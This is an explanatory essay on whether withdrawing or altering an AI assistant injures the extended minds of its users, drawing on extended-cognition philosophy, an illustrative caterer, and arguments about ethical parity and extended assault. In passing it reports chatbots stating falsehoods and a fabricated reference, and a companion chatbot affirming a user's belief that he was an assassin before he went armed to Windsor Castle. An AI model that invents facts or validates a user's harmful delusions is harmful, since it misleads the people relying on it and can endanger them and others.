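# Is removing an AI system a harm to the extended cognition of its users?

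## What does it mean for a mind to extend into an AI assistant?

Extended cognition is the view that things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking, rather than just aids to it. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) is the best-known statement of this view, and its main example is a paper notebook. The view now matters in practice because companies retire, alter and switch off AI assistants. If an assistant is part of somebody's mind, switching it off takes something away from that mind.

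Suppose Teresa runs a catering business alone and has relied on an AI assistant for two years. She tells it about each booking as it comes in and keeps no other record. The assistant reminds her whom to call, breaks the work for a 200-guest wedding into a week of tasks, and turns her half-sentences into letters to suppliers. One morning she opens the app and finds a notice that the service has ended. Her brain has not changed overnight, but she cannot say where she is due at noon, and a letter that used to take five minutes takes most of the morning.

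Most people would say that Teresa has lost a useful service, much as she might lose her van. But she could also be described as having lost some of her memory and ability to plan, and the company as having done this to her. That would make the closure a cognitive injury, meaning damage to a person's capacity to think, remember, plan or regulate emotion, rather than a loss of property or convenience. Whether this second description can be literally true depends first on what can be part of a mind.

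### Otto, Inga and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers imagine a person judging whether a shape on a screen will fit into a slot. She might turn the shape in her imagination, press a button that turns it on the screen, or, in some future, use a brain implant that turns it as fast as the button does. They argue that the implant's work would surely count as part of her thinking, and that the button does the same computational job. The remaining difference is that the button's work happens outside the skull, and whether that matters is the point in dispute.

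David Kirsh and Paul Maglio studied players of the video game Tetris, who press a button to rotate pieces. They calculated that rotating a piece 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while rotating it mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Players also used the button to find out whether pieces would fit, so part of their problem-solving took place on the screen.

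The parity principle comes from such cases. Under this principle, where something happens should not decide whether it counts as thinking. If an outside object does a job for someone working on a task, and we would readily call the same job thinking had her brain done it, we should count the object as part of her thinking too.

Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs, as well as cognitive processing, can extend outside the head. They compare two people, Inga and Otto. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere, writing down new information and looking up old information when he needs it. He hears of the same exhibition, finds 53rd Street in the notebook, and goes. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it, just as people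 believe thousands of things they are not thinking about. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, and that the notebook entry was part of his belief.

An obvious objection is that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step to the explanation of nearly everything Otto does, much like explaining Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory. They also imagine a twin, physically identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook lists the museum on 51st Street and who therefore walks there. Because the two men behave differently despite having identical bodies, the difference in their beliefs must lie in the notebooks. These arguments assume that information counts as a belief because of the role it plays in guiding action. Someone who thinks a belief also needs a particular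 kind of inner process has no reason to accept their conclusion about Otto.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's case:

1. The notebook is a constant in his life, and where its information would be relevant he rarely acts without consulting it.
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
3. He endorses it automatically, which is to say that he accepts what he reads without checking it, as people normally accept their own memories.
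4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers proposed the fourth condition, that the person has consciously endorsed the information in the past, only tentatively, since someone might acquire a belief subliminally or through memory tampering without ever endorsing it. Ardoline and Lenzo (2025), who apply the theory to large internet platforms, drop the condition because Otto would trust and use an entry forged in his notebook while he slept exactly as he does the rest. But Clark warned in 2008, as Heersmink and Sutton (2018) recount in *Cognition and the Web*, that without the condition people would count as holding an absurd number of beliefs, because so much information they have never seen is within easy reach. This disagreement matters more for assistants than for notebooks, because much of what an assistant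 offers is new to the person reading it.

The link between person and resource may also break occasionally. Otto can't use his notebook in the shower or read it in the dark, but we don't conclude that Inga loses her beliefs when she is asleep or drunk. Clark and Chalmers ask only that the information be available in most situations where it would be useful. Permanent removal is different. If the outside part goes, they write, the person's competence will drop "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". Near the end of their paper, they briefly suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes matter morally as much as interfering with the person. The philosopher Neil Levy later made this idea more precise as an "ethical parity principle".

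### Outside parts that do not resemble inner ones

Entries in a notebook stay as they were written, whereas memories in the brain blend, interfere with one another and shift with later experience. Critics of the parity principle took such differences as evidence that Otto's notebook could not be doing what Inga's brain does. Sutton, in *Exograms and Interdisciplinarity*, sees them as the reason people use notebooks at all. On his complementarity principle, the outer parts of a thinking system need not copy the format or workings of the inner ones. They can do quite different jobs, as long as inner and outer parts work together. Menary (2007), in *Cognitive Integration*, similarly argues that handling external symbols is itself part of thinking, and that inner and outer processes form one complementary whole.

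Sutton's example comes from Evelyn Tribble's study of the Shakespearean stage. Between 1594 and 1597, a leading actor such as Edward Alleyn had to retain about 71 roles, 52 or 53 of them new. He never had the full text of a play, only a part-script with minimal cues. A large sheet, probably on a wall backstage, listed the scenes and entrances but not the exits. Historians had puzzled over how anyone could perform from such thin documents. Tribble's answer is that the documents only had to get an actor to the right place at the right moment, because the verse, the stage and the other actors prompted the rest. Neither document resembles anything in an actor's memory, and the company could not have managed its repertory without them.

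Without resemblance as the test, it is harder to say where a mind ends. Heersmink (2014), in *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems*, proposes eight scales for rating a person and a tool: how information flows between them, how reliably the tool is available, how durable the relationship is, how much the person trusts the tool, how fluently she uses it, how easily she understands what it presents, how well it suits her in particular, and how much using it has changed her own abilities. The higher the pair scores, the closer their cognitive integration. He sets no threshold, and he does not claim that everything that complements the brain is part of the mind, since a great many things do.

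Treating extension as a matter of degree is more realistic than ruling the assistant either in or out, but it is less convenient for a question about harm. It can show that Teresa is more closely coupled to her assistant than to her wall calendar without settling whether the assistant was ever part of her. Ardoline and Lenzo accept this and treat the harm of a worsening service as proportional to how closely it and its user are coupled.

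### Aids, scaffolds and shared systems

The main rival view is embedded cognition. Its defenders agree that people rely heavily on their surroundings, and that some tasks would be impossible without them, but they hold that thinking happens inside the person. An embedded theorist can accept all the facts about how Otto relies on his notebook, including his helplessness without it, and conclude that he has a damaged memory and an excellent aid.

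Both camps can call the notebook a scaffold, meaning an outside resource that supports thinking, whether or not it is part of the mind. Ardoline and Lenzo report an argument by the philosopher Kim Sterelny, who compares scaffolds with cooking. Fire and pots have changed what humans can digest and, over time, the human gut. We could hardly live without them, but it would be odd to call a saucepan part of anyone's digestive system. Sterelny allows that the extended mind may exist, as a limiting case in which the dependence is especially tight.

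Philosophers disagree about where the limit falls. Carter and Palermos, in *The Ethics of Extended Cognition*, borrow a test from the mathematics of dynamical systems. Two things form a single system when each continuously affects the other through feedback loops. By this test, a shopping list or a phone's list of contacts is only embedded, because the influence runs one way, from the list to the reader. A person working through a long calculation on paper forms one system with the paper, since each line she writes changes what she does next. The test is clearer than the criteria of trust and availability, but it is hard to reconcile with the case that started the debate. Otto looks up an address much as a shopper reads a list, so the test seems to exclude him. Yet Carter and Palermos themselves count someone who habitually stores and retrieves information with quill and paper as an early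 example of extended memory.

People use scaffolds for cognitive offloading, which means handing a mental task to something outside the head. Setting a reminder is one example. Another is the sketching Heersmink describes, in which a designer puts an idea on paper because a mental image holds too little detail and is hard to reinterpret. The term leaves open whether the tool is part of the mind.

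Distributed cognition shifts attention from the individual to the group. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins describes the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 airliner preparing to land. As the plane slows, the crew must extend panels on the wings at the right speeds, which depend on the plane's weight, or the wings will stop producing enough lift. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, one pilot reads the weight from a display and turns a booklet of printed cards to the matching page. At 122,000 pounds, the card gives 227 knots as the lowest safe speed for manoeuvring with the panels in, and 128 knots for landing with the flaps fully out. The pilots slide small markers, known as speed bugs, to speeds like these on the rims of their airspeed dials, and then need only watch the needle approach a marker.

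Hutchins thinks it is a mistake to call the markers memory aids, because the pilots' memories are no better than before. The pilots now do an easier task, judging whether a needle is near a mark, and the whole arrangement of people, cards and dials does the remembering. If the cards and markers were removed, the cockpit would lose its memory even though each pilot would know as much as before. Extended cognition would treat an outside part as belonging to one person's mind. The study of distributed cognition can leave open whose mind is at stake, so it better fits an office whose staff all work through the same assistant.

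Transactive memory is a form of extended cognition that most couples will recognise. The psychologist Daniel Wegner developed the idea in the 1980s to describe how people in close relationships divide up remembering. One partner knows the insurance details, the other knows the birthdays, and each remembers whom to ask. As Heersmink and Sutton describe his theory, members of such a group keep track of who knows what, pass new information to whoever is best placed to hold it, and plan where to look when they need it back. They often know where to find something instead of knowing it themselves. Heersmink and Sutton doubt that the Web does enough of this give and take to count as a full partner, but people still commonly rely on a source in this way without the exchange going both ways. The risk is that they lose access to the source. On Tuesday morning, Teresa still remembers that the assistant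 has Friday's address, but she can no longer get it from the assistant.

### Ways of losing an assistant

Withdrawal here means any event that ends a user's access to an AI system, or to the version she relied on. These events differ in what the user loses.

When a provider retires a model, it withdraws the model on a planned date, usually after an announcement, known as deprecation, and often offers a successor. Whether the user loses more than the model depends on how the provider built the assistant. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe a system that answers questions about Clark's philosophy from 58 of his publications, stored in a database separate from the language model. Software finds the passages closest to each question and gives them to the model along with the question. The team tested the system with one OpenAI model and report that it works just as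 well with newer ones. An assistant that stored its notes on Teresa in the same way could change models without losing any of her bookings. She would still lose the old model's way of planning and drafting, and any habits she had built around it.

In the reverse case, a user loses her account or the assistant's stored memory. The model responds as fluently as before but no longer has any information about her. This is the closest equivalent to Otto losing his notebook. As Levy observed, Otto could buy a new notebook, but it wouldn't contain his notes.

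A provider can also change how a system behaves while keeping its name. Ardoline and Lenzo describe this happening with Google's search engine, which came to place advertisements where the most relevant results used to be. A user who can no longer tell advertisements from relevant results stops accepting results automatically, so the service may no longer meet the conditions for being part of her thinking, even though she never lost access to it. A user who doesn't notice the change keeps trusting the service as before.

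Temporary outages are the mildest case. If they are rare and short, they are like Otto being without his notebook in the shower. If the assistant were often down when Teresa needed it, there would have been little reason to count it as part of her mind.

In her case, the whole service closed. The closure removed the model, the notes and the account at once, and whatever she uses next will start without her records unless the company let her copy them first.

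## Do today's assistants count as part of a user's mind?

An assistant with stored memory is the closest current product to Otto's notebook. In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) imagines "LLM-Otto", who asks a chatbot that keeps a record of their conversations to remind him of his favourite places in New York. He can reach the chatbot easily, and its answers draw on what he has told it. After long use, he trusts it and hardly notices that he is using it, and it helps him remember things he couldn't remember alone. Osler concludes that the remembering is spread across LLM-Otto and the chatbot, and that the two are highly integrated.

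The example of Teresa covers only one of the things assistants do. Her assistant gives back what she wrote, as a notebook would, but it also selects which notes to bring up and writes plans and letters she has never seen. It might therefore count as part of her memory but not as part of her planning.

### Availability, access and personalisation

A phone app can be as constantly to hand as a notebook, as long as the network works, the account stays open and the company keeps running the service. But the availability condition also concerns use, since Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook. *Memory in the Loop* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, distinguishes availability from use. A store of information can be fast and always available, but the program around it determines whether it is consulted. Teresa has to ask the assistant, and the assistant's software has to check her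 notes before the model replies. If the software doesn't check them, she gets a fluent answer that doesn't reflect the booking.

Access can fail even when the software does search. Smart and colleagues asked their question-answering system about Clark's cat, Lolo. It answered correctly when Clark's publications were split into 7,931 paragraph-sized pieces. When they were split into 1,086 longer sections, the software missed the relevant passage and the system did not identify Clark as a cat owner. Otto can leaf through his notebook if an entry doesn't turn up at once, but Teresa often can't tell whether her assistant has lost Friday's address or merely failed to find it. Occasional misses need not disqualify the assistant because, as *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* points out, the standard is the accessibility of biological memory, and people sometimes struggle to recover their own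 memories too.

Personalisation makes the assistant a better candidate than a search engine, but the provider controls much of it. Osler supposes that the company moves LLM-Otto's conversation history behind a paywall. When he asks about his favourite places, the chatbot still answers, but with a generic list of popular ones. His memory has changed, and he may not notice. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, responds to this kind of worry with an extra condition. The user must remain able to judge whether the tool is still worth relying on and to decide whether to keep using it. Few assistants would do well on this test, since providers can change them without the user's knowledge. But the condition looks too demanding, because people can't inspect or refuse most changes in their own brains. The parity principle therefore gives little reason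 to demand such control over an external part.

Teresa and her assistant score high on several of the eight scales Heersmink proposed for rating a person's relationship with a tool. Information flows both ways, the relationship has lasted two years, the assistant suits her in particular, and using it has changed how she works. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues examined how easily people use and understand the 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, and how far they trust them. They argue that with practice users stop noticing the interface, much as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer, and that most of the text is easy to understand. But the models' workings are opaque to users, who don't know exactly what data the companies trained them on or why a model gave a particular answer.

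Heersmink and colleagues argue that this combination of ease and opacity, together with a conversational manner, encourages people to trust chatbots more than they should. Trust is the user's attitude, whereas trustworthiness depends on how well the system does its job and how clearly it signals its limits. The scales for integration measure trust but not trustworthiness. A high score therefore shows that a person and an assistant are closely integrated, but not whether the integration benefits her.

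### Endorsement and checking

Otto accepts what he reads in his notebook without checking it, but a careful user of a language model often checks its answers, because models can state falsehoods as fluently as facts. In March 2023, Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT when Leonardo da Vinci painted the Mona Lisa, and it answered 1815, almost 300 years after his death. They also asked Bard for a short essay defending the extended mind, with references. One reference was to a 2012 book by "J. Sutton and P. Levy". No such book exists, but a newcomer to the field could easily have believed it did, because John Sutton and Neil Levy both write on the subject.

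Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that, strictly speaking, a language model that someone uses well fails the original conditions, because it is "consulted, not extended". The model would meet them for someone who believes whatever it writes. If so, shutting down an assistant could harm the minds of its careless users but only inconvenience the careful ones, which is hard to accept.

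One could drop the condition of automatic endorsement. *AI Extenders* (Hernández-Orallo and Vold, 2019) doesn't include it among the requirements for an outside resource to be properly integrated, which are that the resource be a constant in the person's life, highly accessible and reliable. But in the original argument, endorsement helped to explain why Otto's notebook guides him as a belief would, while a newspaper he reads every day and half distrusts does not.

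It seems better to treat endorsement as a matter of degree. *AI as IA* (2025) reports Clark's later wording, that the person should "more or less" automatically endorse the information. *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* adds that this leaves room for some critical scrutiny, since people sometimes question their own memories. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) describe a taxi driver who always has her navigation app on and follows it without question as long as everything seems to be going well. She trusts it by default but would presumably stop following it if it sent her towards a river.

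Trust can also vary with the task. Teresa may accept Friday's address at once, because she supplied it herself, but still look up what the assistant tells her about food-safety law. People treat their own memories similarly, trusting them for faces but double-checking dates. On this view, the address is a fair candidate for part of her memory, while the legal advice is something she has consulted. This reply would fail if she checked everything the assistant produced, because the assistant would then be only a source of suggestions. But checking everything makes less sense as models become more accurate, so sensible users may come to resemble Otto more than they did in 2023.

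According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark argues in a 2025 paper that generative AI systems can in principle be parts of extended minds, and he calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning critical habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading the thinker. This advice is compatible with automatic endorsement if most of the criticism comes early. A user could find out which tasks an assistant does reliably and then rely on it for those, as she might with a new colleague.

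Hernández-Orallo and Vold's category of the "AI extender" focuses on dependence rather than trust. They define a cognitive extender as an external element, coupled to a person, that enables or improves her thinking so that she loses all of the benefit, or more, when it is absent. She can lose more than the benefit if her own ability has declined in the meantime. In their example of translation, someone who hands a whole novel to the machine has outsourced the job, while someone who studies the machine's output and learns from it has internalized the skill. Extension falls between the two, when she works through the text with the machine, leaves it the easy sentences, and corrects it where she knows it makes mistakes.

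The concept of an extender describes much everyday use better than the notebook does, but it brings two difficulties. First, Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the tool's lack of autonomy "crucial", because a person and an autonomous tool would be collaborating, with neither extending the other. Today's assistants can carry out long tasks without supervision, and even in 2023 Heersmink and colleagues thought that chatbots had taken over much of the work that users of a word processor do themselves. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) proposes a separate category for such cases, halfway between what a person intends from within and what an outside process adds. Second, the definition of an extender already includes a loss on removal, so calling Teresa's assistant an extender is not evidence that removing it damages her mind.

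### Feedback, control and redundancy

Carter and Palermos take a test from dynamical systems theory that counts things linked by continuous feedback as one system. The test doesn't involve endorsement. They give two reasons for it. First, feedback can produce abilities that neither part has alone, so these abilities can belong only to the whole. Second, feedback makes it impossible to divide the process neatly into what one part sends and what the other receives.

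Teresa's request for Friday's address looks much like reading a shopping list, which fails the test because the influence runs only one way. When she drafts a letter with the model, the influence runs both ways. She types half a sentence and the model turns it into a paragraph. She objects to the tone, and the next draft includes a discount, which makes her rethink the price. After twenty exchanges, the letter may contain an offer that was in neither her first message nor the model's first reply. The first reason for treating them as one system therefore applies. The second is more doubtful, because a chat log is a list of separate inputs and outputs. Heersmink distinguishes one-way influence, two-way influence and continuous mutual influence. A chat clearly involves two-way influence, and a program that completes her sentences as she types comes closer to continuous mutual influence.

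When she looks up an address, she does well on the original four conditions and badly on the feedback test, while the reverse is true when she drafts a letter. A long talk with a human colleague would also pass the feedback test, so it is doubtful that this test alone can distinguish part of a person's mind from a partner.

Smart and colleagues ask whether a language model could itself have an extended mind, with a database as its notebook. They answer no for their own system because the model never decided to search the database, whereas Otto decides to open his notebook. A separate program controlled the process, taking the question, running the search, calling the model and collecting the reply. One could just as well say the model was part of the program's process. The three authors don't all agree on how much this matters, and they leave the question open for newer models that decide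 when to search.

The same question arises for users. Teresa starts the process when she asks for an address, but the assistant starts it when it sends an unprompted reminder. Smart and colleagues think that information fetched for Otto by a helper called George might still belong to Otto's extended mind if George responds to Otto's requests or anticipates his needs. By that standard, a reminder could qualify. An agent that works overnight on a job Teresa described in one line fits less well, because she takes no part in most of the work.

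They also consider whether an outside resource can count if the person could manage without it. The question arose because their model already contained a good deal of information about Clark. When the database was switched off and the model was instructed to impersonate him, it answered some questions almost as well as before. They conclude that this overlap does not weaken the case for extension, provided the outside information shapes the answer. Someone who could multiply 777 by 999 in her head is still thinking with pen and paper when she uses them. If they are right, an assistant could be part of a person's mind even if she would cope quite well without it, so showing that it was part of her mind would not be enough to show that she lost much when it was removed.

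### Does close coupling make a thing part of the mind?

Even if Teresa's assistant passed every test so far, the philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa would deny that it was part of her mind. They say defenders of extended cognition move too quickly from "this interacts closely with a thinking process" to "this is part of the thinking process". In one of their examples, a metal strip in a thermostat bends as the temperature changes. The strip is closely coupled to the room and the air conditioner, but the bending happens only in the strip. Thinking might likewise depend on a notebook at every step and still happen only in the head.

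They also propose, as a mark of the cognitive, that thinking involves representations that have meaning in their own right, whereas writing in a notebook means something only because people have agreed how to read it.

The thermostat poses a problem for the feedback test. A thermostat and a room form a feedback loop and together make one system for controlling temperature, but that doesn't make the room a thermometer. Similarly, feedback might show that Teresa and her assistant make one system for writing letters without showing that the whole system thinks.

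Clark has replied that coupling alone was never supposed to make an outside part cognitive. Coupling brings the part into a larger system, and its contribution is cognitive because of what it does there, such as storing the information that guides a person's actions. The part need not think by itself, just as a single neuron doesn't think but can still be part of a mind. This answers the charge of a simple fallacy, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that minds need a special kind of inner process as well as the right kind of role.

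Smart and colleagues suggest another way to avoid the demand for a mark of the cognitive. Anyone unhappy calling a retrieval process "cognitive" can call it computation, which can also extend beyond a system's boundary. That may be enough for their purpose of understanding AI systems, but it doesn't establish cognitive injury, because damage to an extended computation isn't by itself damage to anybody's mind.

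Robert Rupert objects that embedded cognition explains the same facts as extended cognition with less upheaval in psychology. Human memory has regular quirks. For instance, people remember words better when they have produced them than when they have only read them, and old associations make new ones harder to learn. Otto's notebook has no such quirks, so a science of memory that included notebooks would have fewer general findings. Rupert also places the mind in the integrated set of abilities that persists as a person moves from one task to the next. That would exclude Teresa's assistant, which she uses for only some tasks.

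Michael Wheeler, who defends extended cognition, replies that the quirks are features of human brains that memory need not have. A creature without them could still remember things, so requiring them assumes that all memory must work as it does in human heads. Sutton's view that external parts can do different jobs from internal ones supports the same reply. But neither point shows that psychologists would gain anything by redrawing the boundary of the mind, and on that question Rupert's argument is stronger. Both theories predict that Teresa will miss her noon appointment, so watching her struggle can't show which is right.

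### Which component would be the part?

"The assistant" can refer to several things, and a provider can remove one while leaving the others. The model's weights are the numbers, fixed during training, that determine how it responds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares them to long-term knowledge, which only further training can change. It compares the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, to working memory. Millions of people may use the same weights, but that alone doesn't stop the weights from being part of a user's mind, since a couple can share an address book and both rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook. However, the weights needn't contain anything about Teresa, and they do nothing for her while they are only stored on a server. If anything in the assistant belongs to her thinking, it is the model processing her messages, which it does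 only while producing a reply.

Her stored notes are the best match for Otto's notebook. They are about her, they last, and she approved most of the information when she supplied it. They can also remain after the model is removed. But the notes alone can't draft a letter or divide wedding planning into a week of tasks.

The interface is a weaker candidate. Hernández-Orallo and Vold observe that a person using a calculator has to master only the buttons. The buttons give her access to the calculation, much as reading glasses give Otto access to his notebook. If he broke his glasses, he couldn't read his notes until he replaced them, but he would still have the notes. Teresa's prompting habits are in her head, so they are part of her mind on any theory. She keeps them after the closure, although she may have no further use for some of them.

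It makes more sense to start with an ability and ask what carries it out. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that an ability missing from a bare model can appear once the model is part of a larger system. In its example, the cooperative card game Hanabi, models failed to coordinate until steps for reasoning and checking were added, and then played reasonably. Teresa relies on her notes and the software that searches them to remember addresses, and on the running model and whatever it has stored about her customers and her style to draft letters. Deleting her notes would therefore affect her memory most, and withdrawing the model would mostly affect her drafting.

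### Four kinds of user

The results differ a good deal between users. A programmer who edits code line by line with an assistant is in a tight loop with it, even if she tests everything it writes. If she hands an agent a whole task and comes back the next day, she is much more like someone who sends a novel out for translation. Someone with severe memory loss may accept stored entries automatically, partly because he has no other record to check them against.

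It is hard to say whether a companion chatbot counts as part of its user's mind, because the user may experience it as someone else. Osler discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle in 2021 with a loaded crossbow after a companion chatbot had affirmed his belief that he was an assassin. She analyzes the chatbot as both a tool for his thinking and what seemed to be another person confirming it. *LLM-"friends" are hostile scaffolds in the age of loneliness* (2026) argues that such products serve companies that profit from users' social difficulties. A scaffold can be closely integrated with a person's thinking and still work against that person's interests.

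The table assumes typical use in each case and treats every test as a matter of degree.

| User | Available and regularly consulted | Easy access to the right information | Accepted without checking | Personalised | Continuous two-way feedback | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional searcher | Available, seldom consulted | Yes, for general facts | Varies, with no settled habit | Hardly | No, mostly single questions | An outside aid |
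| Programmer | Yes, during work | Good if the assistant can read the project | Partly, since she tests the code | To the project more than to her | Strong in line-by-line work, weak when an agent works alone | Possible extension in close work, outsourcing when she hands over whole tasks |
| Person with memory loss | Yes, throughout the day | Good if the search finds his notes | Mostly, often for lack of any other record | Strongly | Weak for simple look-ups | The best case under the original conditions, though the feedback test may exclude it |
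| Companion user | Yes, often daily | Good while the chat history lasts | Often, especially about herself | Strongly | Strong in long conversations | Closely integrated, but perhaps as a seeming partner and not as a part of her |

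## Why would damage to an external aid be an injury to a person?

Clark and Chalmers compared losing an external part with losing part of the brain in that both lower competence. Without his notebook, Otto will fail to find the museum, as he might after some kinds of brain damage. But two events can lower someone's competence equally without being the same kind of harm. A broken leg and a cancelled bus can both keep a man from getting to work, but only the broken leg is an injury.

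The moral case depends on why brain damage is bad for people. Suppose someone slips Inga a drug that erases every address she knows and does nothing else. She feels fine, but most people would say she has been seriously injured, because of what she can no longer do. Now suppose someone burns Otto's notebook, which held the same addresses. He loses the same ability and will miss it in the same situations. If the drug harmed Inga so seriously because it took away that ability, it is hard to see why Otto's loss should be a lesser kind of harm just because his addresses were on paper.

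Philosophers who argue this way often compare the loss with violence. Ardoline and Lenzo quote Karina Vold, who writes that stealing Otto's notebook is more like kicking him in the head than like stealing his gym bag. David Chalmers writes that if the extended-mind hypothesis is right, stealing a smartphone is "more akin to assault" than to theft. *The ethics of extension* (Stronge, 2026) discusses this passage in an argument about technology companies. The gym bag is a fair contrast, since Otto thinks just as well without it, but the comparison with a kick is less fair. A kick hurts and frightens him, might kill him, and does unpredictable damage to his abilities, whereas the thief takes only what the notebook did for him. The theft is more like Inga's drug, which is still a troubling comparison.

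### The ethical parity principle

Neil Levy works on neuroethics, which includes moral questions about drugs, implants and magnetic stimulation that change how the brain works. He argued in *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis* (2007) that if minds extend, changing a person's surroundings can count as intervening in her mind. We should then ask which interventions to allow, and under what conditions, rather than whether to allow any. His book *Neuroethics*, from the same year, turns this thought into the ethical parity principle. Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, sets out its two forms:

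- In the strong form, the mind extends into the environment, and so changing the outside props of thought is, other things equal, ethically on a par with changing the brain.
- In the weak form, changing the props is on a par with changing the brain only to the extent that our reasons for objecting to the brain change also apply to the change in the surroundings. This form requires only that the mind be embedded in those surroundings.

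The weak form applies to each moral objection separately. Yoshida (2007), in *Seminar “Reading Levy’s Neuroethics” Session 3*, gives some examples. If mind-reading is wrong because it invades privacy, reading someone's diary is wrong for the same reason. If improving one person's memory is unfair because it gives her an advantage over others, replacing her paper notebook with an electronic organiser is also unfair. Yoshida reports that Levy accepted the strong form but based the book's discussions on the weak one.

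We can apply the same test to the closure of Teresa's assistant. The closure took away some of her abilities, which is partly why brain damage is bad. But it didn't cause her pain, threaten her health or invade her body, as brain damage can. So on the weak form, her complaint overlaps with that of someone with a brain injury but isn't equally serious.

Parity can also push our judgments in either direction. Levy used it largely to question people's special alarm about drugs and brain stimulation. If we don't mind giving someone an organiser, perhaps we shouldn't mind a pill with the same effect. But someone who sees little wrong with withdrawing a piece of software could also accept parity and conclude that an equally limited loss inside the head isn't serious either. Few people would say that about Inga and the drug, but parity makes the loss of an outside part look serious only when combined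 with our judgment about her.

Heinrichs argues that the strong form doesn't follow from the extended mind alone. It needs an unstated premise, for instance that everything contributing to how a mind works has the same moral value and the same claim to protection. He asks whether taking Otto's notebook is really on a par with destroying the part of his brain that still remembers to use it. He also asks whether covering the paper on which someone is doing sums is on a par with disrupting her brain with magnetic pulses while she calculates.

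Defenders can answer the question about Otto by saying that he could start another notebook if he lost his, but no notebook would help him if he lost the habit of consulting them. The words "other things equal" already allow for that difference. Levy also accepts that risky procedures are worse than safe ones that achieve the same effect. But the unstated premise is too strong even for parts inside the head, since losing the ability to recognise faces is much worse than forgetting a phone number.

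A more plausible view is that similar losses of ability matter to a similar degree, wherever the lost part was. Joel Anderson, whom Heinrichs also discusses, defends something close to this. He holds that two technological props are ethically on a par, other things equal, if they do the same job and are equally unobtrusive to the person using them. On a principle of this kind, anyone who calls the loss of an assistant "brain damage" also has to say which ability the user lost and how much it mattered to her.

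### The Argument for Extended Assault

Carter and Palermos apply similar reasoning to the law. They describe assault as the actual or intended use of force against another person without consent, and then give what they call the Argument for Extended Assault:

1. Personal assault is intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties.
2. Outside objects can partly make up our mental faculties, as long as they are properly integrated with the rest of our thinking.
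3. So someone who intentionally compromises an integrated object plausibly commits personal assault.

They don't try to prove the second premise. They use continuous two-way feedback as their test of integration, and argue that if extended cognition is true, ordinary ideas about assault already cover some attacks on devices. They present this conclusion as worth serious consideration but don't recommend it.

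Carter and Palermos base the first premise partly on an English judgment, *R v Chan-Fook*. Lord Hobhouse held that bodily injury can include injury to the organs, the nervous system, the brain and whatever parts are responsible for a person's mental faculties. Carter and Palermos think the last phrase identifies the protected parts by what they do, which leaves open whether all of them are biological. But Lord Hobhouse wrote of "those parts of his body", so he seems to be specifying which parts of the body matter, not adding anything to the body. Carter and Palermos find stronger support in the political philosopher Gerald Cohen, who describes self-ownership as a right over oneself and one's powers. Teresa's ability to plan a wedding is one of her powers, whatever it depends on.

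The argument also shifts from parts of a person in the first premise to parts of her mental faculties in the second, and some philosophers deny that persons extend even if cognition does. Carter and Palermos reply that they don't need extended persons, because the faculties that make someone the person she is are already extended. That may be enough for a moral claim about harm to faculties. But the first premise, as worded, covers only harm to a part of a person, so they still need to explain why the laptop is part of its user.

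Another objection, raised by a referee, is that damaging a body usually hurts, while damaging a phone doesn't hurt in the same way. Carter and Palermos answer that a sexual attack on an unconscious victim is plainly an assault, so assault doesn't require pain. This seems right, and it also supports the more modest claim that Otto could be injured without feeling it.

In their main example, two people install the same app, in which a hacker has hidden malware that disables both their laptops. One laptop is brand new. The owner of the other has spent a couple of years rearranging its folders, setting up shortcuts and choosing which program opens which file, so that he can do his usual work fluently. In their view, the hacker has damaged the first owner's property but assaulted the second owner. They reject the objection that a device can't be part of a person because the person could buy another.

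The second owner has clearly lost more, but he may not be the victim of a different offence, since the hacker did the same thing to both people and couldn't see how either of them used a laptop. Courts sometimes hold an attacker responsible for unexpectedly severe injuries to a fragile victim, but in those cases the attack was already wrongful contact with a person, whereas here a hidden fact about the victim would turn property damage into assault.

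Companies face a similar problem. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, imagine an employee of a cloud-computing firm who sincerely wants to keep out of users' extended minds. To find out which files belong to those minds, she would have to watch how people use their files, which would invade their privacy. A provider about to delete old accounts may likewise not know which accounts serve as someone's memory and which are forgotten experiments, and it can't easily find out without prying.

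Neil Harbisson is a more vivid case. He was born able to see only in shades of grey. He wears a device, anchored in the bone at the back of his skull, that turns colours into sounds, and he now has a favourite colour, aubergine. In 2004 he persuaded the UK Passport Agency to let him wear the device in his passport photo, arguing, with letters from his doctor and others, that it was part of his body. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off his head.

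Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged the device so that he heard the wrong sounds for colours, but had left the rest of him unhurt. They think this would be the same kind of harm as scrambling the colour vision of someone with healthy eyes. Calling it mere property damage would show "bioprejudice", which means caring too much about what a part is made of and too little about what it does.

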